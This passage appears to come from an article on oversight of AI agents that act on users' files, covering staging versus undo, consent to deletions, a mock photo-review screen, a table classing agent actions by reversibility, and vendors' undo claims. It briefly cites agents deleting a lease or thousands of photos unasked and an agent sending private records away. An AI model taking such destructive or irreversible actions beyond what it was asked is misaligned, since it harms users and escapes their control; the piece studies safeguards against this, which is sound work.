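On the 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99 percent of the time with YoloFS and 98 percent without it. With YoloFS, it needed an average of 0.4 user decisions per task, down from 0.9, and none for work inside the project folder. Codex needed just as few decisions and completed every task.

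These averages leave out the final review. Judging by the list of operations, 81 of the 112 tasks changed files. If the user had reviewed the changes from each of those tasks separately, YoloFS would have needed about 1.1 decisions per task, which is more than Claude Code needed without it. In real work, one review can cover a whole session, so YoloFS probably does reduce the number of decisions, but this depends on people accepting large batches of changes at once.

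### What the user agrees to

In the downloads folder example, a review screen would list `Lease.pdf` among the deleted files. If the woman read that entry and accepted the changes, she would have consented under the description "delete Lease.pdf", which wasn't in the original prompt. Like the results of a trial run, the list doesn't depend on the agent's account. Holding changes also makes it easier to meet O'Neill's requirement that consent be easy to withdraw, since discarding them leaves the lease where it was.

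With staging, the user still consents in advance, because her real files change only after she agrees. If she forgets to review the changes, she keeps her old files. With undo, the agent changes the files first, and they stay changed unless she acts. Her later acceptance can't authorize what the agent did before she saw it. She can consent beforehand to let the agent act on the understanding that she can undo the result, but only if she knows which actions she can undo and for how long.

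A list of changed files can be as hard for a non-programmer to understand as a command. A bookkeeper learns nothing useful from "Modified: ~/.ssh/authorized_keys", and she may not learn much more from the prompt "Read ~/.ssh/id_rsa?". She would recognise the names of her own documents, but she might not know what had changed inside them.

Reviewing finished work also takes attention, which people may have turned to other things. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, eight of the 12 participants wanted to do something else while the agent worked and come back later. One said it was hard to go back after missing a point. Participants in the final study judged finished answers and still accepted nearly half of the wrong ones. Outcomes are easier to judge than code only if the mistake is visible in them.

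### A review screen for a photo folder

A version for non-programmers could show counts and pictures instead of file paths. The following screen is an invented, untested example in which a user has asked an agent to tidy a folder of photographs.

"Nothing in your Photos folder has changed yet. If you accept these changes:"

- You will have 15,102 photos. You have 15,240 now.
- 1,870 photos will get new names based on their dates.
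- 131 photos will go because an identical copy stays.
- 7 photos will go, and no copy stays. *(Thumbnails of all seven appear here.)*

Below this, she sees three buttons labeled "Accept everything", "Accept the new names only" and "Discard everything", and a note that she can restore any removed photo for 60 days after accepting.

Ordinary software can count photos and check whether two files are identical. The screen shows thumbnails only where the user has something to decide, and a user doesn't need to be a programmer to review seven pictures. In Davidov's case, such a screen would have shown that about 15,000 photos would be lost. The real files would not have changed yet, so he could also have shown the screen to his wife, who owned them.

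The restore period needs to be fairly long, because about one in ten affected users in the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected noticed the harm only later. Restoring also has to take account of anything the user has done since. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested this with small text files that an agent had edited and someone else had then edited in a different paragraph. Restoring the whole saved file erased the other person's edit along with the agent's every time. A method that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit, but left the decision to a person when both edits were on the same line. A restore button for photos should similarly work on one photo at a time and warn the user if she has cropped or retouched it since.

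Photographs suit this design because people recognise them at a glance. A spreadsheet thumbnail would look the same after an agent broke a formula, so a reviewer would need to see which totals had changed.

### Reading, sending and paying

YoloFS doesn't control what happens outside the file system. If an agent can read a folder of tax records and use the internet, it can send the records to someone, and discarding the staged changes afterwards won't undo that.

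Waghmare and Sufi say that an earlier state can be restored exactly only if it was recorded in full, the person or program acting can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. They use these three conditions to sort agents' actions into five classes.

| Class | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Listing the files in a folder | Act without asking |
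| Restorable | Editing a private document after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
| Compensable at a known, limited cost | Cancelling a booking for a fixed fee | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
| Hard to recover | Changing who can open a shared folder | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | Emailing a client | Never act without explicit authorization |

A refund compensates for a payment but doesn't undo it, and someone who has read a message still knows what it said after the sender deletes it. Reading a private file changes nothing by itself, but it makes later actions riskier. Once an agent has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's software treats any action that could send that data elsewhere as irreversible unless the destination is on an approved list.

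Software can hold an email as a draft or a purchase in a shopping basket, but it must still ask the user before sending or paying, and the question must state the recipient, the amount or the data involved. While the action is on hold, the agent can't continue as though it had happened, as it can with a staged file, because it doesn't yet have the client's reply or the airline's ticket.

Irreversible actions may be common. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can use, and classed 115 of the 203 that change something as irreversible. The labels are drafts prepared with AI help. When Sufi reviewed a sample, also with AI help, only half of the new ratings matched the draft labels, and most of the others were stricter.

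The researchers also applied their rules to 1,209 recorded agent runs without attacks. The rules would have required approval 1,904 times, nine more than a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. Staging could spare users many questions about private files, but an agent that mostly sends messages and makes bookings would still have to ask often.

### Whether undo makes people careless

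No published experiment seems to have measured whether people check an agent's work less carefully when they can undo it. The nearest evidence comes from *Planning and the user interface* (O'Hara and Payne, 1999). In the first of its three experiments, people solving a sliding puzzle on a computer planned more and finished in fewer moves when only the undo function was made less convenient to use. In the third, a delay after each action had a similar effect on a task like office administration.

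This implies that people plan less when undo is easy, which is often sensible, since planning takes time and a reversible mistake does little harm. But participants in these experiments made every move themselves and could see the result. Someone supervising an agent may not notice a mistake until the restore period has ended, and easy undo gives her less reason to check before then.

People already take shortcuts when they supervise agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A tidy folder could similarly reassure an office worker. Such carelessness is most dangerous when people overestimate what undo covers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises designers to provide an undo button for each reversible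 action and to say plainly when undo is impossible, such as after an email has been sent.

### What products promised in 2025 and 2026

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each of the user's requests, and the `/rewind` command can restore files to an earlier one. It keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and deletes them after about 30 days by default. But it tracks only edits that Claude makes with its file editing tools, so it can't restore files that a shell command has changed. If the agent ran the `find` command in the downloads folder, rewinding would not bring back the lease.

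Other programming agents try to close this gap. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one called OpenDev, which logs the file changes made with its own tools and takes a snapshot at every step that modifies files. The user can reverse changes with a single command, without knowing Git.

Products for the general public tend to promise containment and records more often than file recovery. Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025) announced a preview of Copilot Actions, an agent that works on local files in a "contained, policy-controlled, and auditable environment". According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the agent has its own account, and Windows asks by default before letting it read and change files in six personal folders, including Documents and Pictures, with one setting covering all six. Microsoft also wants users to be able to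 review an agent's plan and see a log of its actions, but it doesn't promise in the article that they can restore a file. Microsoft does offer undo in a much simpler case, where an agent in the Windows Settings app can reverse any setting it changes.

Perplexity, an AI search company, made a broader promise for Personal Computer, an agent that can work in any Mac app. MacRumors' *Perplexity's New Mac App Brings Personal Computer to Pro Users* (2026) reports that the agent creates files in a secure sandbox and that its actions are "auditable and reversible". A user can undo the creation of a file in a sandbox, but not the sending of a message that someone has already read.

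Claude Cowork comes close to staging when it creates something new. Anthropic says Claude delivers finished work to the session, where the user can preview and download it. But Claude can also directly change existing files in a connected folder. The deletion prompt may not cover an unwanted edit that overwrites a document, and Anthropic does not promise in its help pages that the user can restore the earlier version. The user then has to rely on the backups Anthropic recommends.
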